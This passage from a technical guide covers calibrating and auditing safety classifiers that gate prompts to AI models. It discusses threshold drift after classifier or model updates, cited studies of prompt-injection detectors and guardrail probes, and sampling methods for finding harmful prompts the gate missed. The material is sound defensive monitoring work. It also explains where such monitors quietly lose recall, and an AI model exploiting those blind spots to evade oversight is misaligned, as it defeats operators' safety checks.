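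The three protocols work best together. The developer can hold out one dataset, set the threshold on the others, and report recall and the false positive rate (FPR) separately on the held-out data. The developer can also test the classifier on prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. These tests don't replace a trial on the operator's own traffic, which public datasets resemble only loosely.

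### When the classifier changes

A new classifier needs a new threshold even if the traffic stays the same. The clearest measurement of this comes from outside safety, in *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026). Talukder and Haque studied an assistant that listens to a conversation and occasionally offers its user a short hint. Its gate decides when to offer a hint by comparing a score with a threshold, as a safety gate does. They compared six candidate gates and found the threshold at which each would interrupt at 2% of the moments when no hint was needed.

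| Gate | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Threshold for 10% false alarms | Recall at 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.725 | 0.370 | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.710 | 0.350 | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.680 | 0.360 | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 0.445 | 76.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.355 | 0.100 | 65.6% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.205 | 0.060 | 55.0% |

The highest threshold is 3.5 times the lowest for the same task and budget. If a developer replaced the smaller Gemma gate with Llama and kept the threshold of 0.205, the false alarm rate would exceed 10%, more than five times the budget, because Llama already reaches 10% at 0.360. If the developer instead replaced Llama with the smaller Gemma and kept Llama's threshold, the gate would flag few prompts. Talukder and Haque found that the smaller Gemma model lost up to 28 points of F1 at another model's threshold.

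The scores can shift even when the new classifier is nominally the same. In *PIDS-Bench*, five DeBERTa training runs differed only in random seed, yet the thresholds with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The detectors performed almost equally well, so the range mostly reflects how little F1 changes between those values. An operator who needs a particular recall or FPR still has to set the threshold again after retraining. Rewording the instructions can also shift the scores of a language model used as a judge. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, recall on hidden injections across four versions of the instructions ranged from 11%, at an FPR of 1.4%, to 93%, at an FPR of 18.9%.

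Gates that read the protected model's internal state also have another weakness, because updating that model changes their input. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold for a 1% FPR, froze the probe and threshold, and then replaced the model with its updated version. They examined 18 cases, covering 16 updates of public models. The FPR at least doubled in ten cases and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the worked example, that would mean about 15,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

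The problem did not show up in AUROC, which moved by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. For example, if harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, 1% of harmless prompts exceed it. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations would push about 15% of harmless prompts over the same threshold. Scores for harmful prompts would rise by the same amount, so the ranking and AUROC would not change.

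To correct the false-alarm rate after a system update, the operator can rescore the stored harmless prompts that originally set the threshold, then reset it so that 1% of them are flagged. This requires no new labels. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report this repair in detail, it brought the average FPR to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. They also cite a similar study in which the reset worked only if the stored prompts came from the same population as the original ones. Resetting the threshold on Dolly would presumably repeat the error in *Beyond AUROC*.

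Recall can't be measured on harmless prompts, though. If the gate has a recall floor, the operator also needs to keep the labelled harmful prompts and score them with the new classifier. The operator can then run the old and new gates side by side on live traffic for a few days and check the prompts on which they disagree for unexpected results before switching.

### Finding harmful prompts that passed

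After launch, operators can easily estimate precision from a random sample of flagged prompts. In the worked example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 90 harmful ones, enough for a decent estimate. The flag rate is also a fair guide to the FPR, because almost all flags are false alarms, but it is a poor guide to recall. If recall fell from 98% to 49%, the number of flags would drop by only 4.5%, which an operator could easily mistake for a normal dip in traffic.

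To measure recall, someone has to look for harmful prompts among those the gate let through. In the example 94,535 prompts pass each day, and 10 of them are harmful. A random audit of 1,000 can expect to find

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{10}{94{,}535} \approx 0.1$$

harmful prompts. Nine audits in ten would find none, and finding none proves little. With 95% confidence, it rules out a harmful share above roughly 0.3%, but 0.3% of the passed prompts is about 280 a day. Together with the 490 catches, that supports a claim of only 63% recall. To support 95%, the auditors would need to read about 11,000 passed prompts without finding a single harmful one.

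Sampling weighted by score makes better use of the labels. If the gate is any good, the harmful prompts it misses should tend to score higher than the harmless ones it passes, so auditors read more of the prompts just below the threshold. They then correct for having looked harder there. If each draw selects prompt $i$ with probability $q_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, the estimated number of misses after $n$ draws is

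$$\widehat{\text{misses}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

A harmful prompt that had a small chance of being selected counts as many harmful prompts in the estimate. The estimate is right on average as long as every prompt the classifier passes has some chance of being selected.

A simple version divides the passed prompts into two bands by score. Suppose 8 of the 10 misses are among the 4,535 highest-scoring passed prompts, and auditors use 800 of their 1,000 labels on that band.

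| Passed prompts | Number | Harmful | Audited | Expected finds | Each find counts as |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 4,535 | 8 | 800 | 1.4 | 5.7 misses |
| All others | 90,000 | 2 | 200 | 0.004 | 450 misses |

Auditors will now find an average of 1.4 harmful prompts per audit, about 13 times as many as with the random audit. Over a month of daily audits, that is roughly 42 instead of three. They will still almost never find one in the lower band, so they will usually estimate about 8 misses a day instead of 10. On rare occasions, a single harmful prompt found there will add 450 to the estimate.

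*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) presents a more refined method for data where the rare class may be one item in a million. The method starts from a model of how likely each item is to belong to that class and updates the sampling as labels come in. In tests with a fixed number of labels, its estimates had a lower average squared error than those of existing methods.

Weighting the audit by score helps only if the scores contain some information about where the misses are. If the gate gives every passed prompt a score of exactly 0, the audit is random again, and weighting by raw logits helps only when rounding caused the ties. Confident misses make the weighted audit worse than a random one. If all ten harmful prompts score near zero and sit in the lower band, the 200 labels there would find 0.02 of them on average, a fifth of what the plain random audit would find. The auditors would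 read 800 prompts just below the threshold, find nothing and conclude that the gate was working well. Attacks that Biswas's detectors missed scored close to zero, which suggests that this is a realistic danger.

A score from a different classifier is a better guide in that situation. Suppose the operator runs the second-stage classifier on all of one day's passed prompts, and it again catches 95% of harmful prompts and flags 2% of harmless ones. It would flag about 1,900 prompts, nine or ten of them harmful. Reading them would take 63 hours at two minutes each, which is feasible occasionally but hardly every day. The auditors still need a small random sample of the remaining prompts to look for harmful ones that both classifiers missed.

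Operators can also send a fixed set of known harmful prompts through the gate every day. This quickly detects a broken update or a threshold that someone copied from the old classifier. It can't detect a new kind of attack, because the test prompts stay the same. Reports from users, investigations of banned accounts and harmful answers caught by a response check can supply new examples, and each confirmed miss belongs in the set used to choose the next threshold. But these sources find only some kinds of miss, so the share of these examples that the gate catches is not an estimate of its recall on live traffic.
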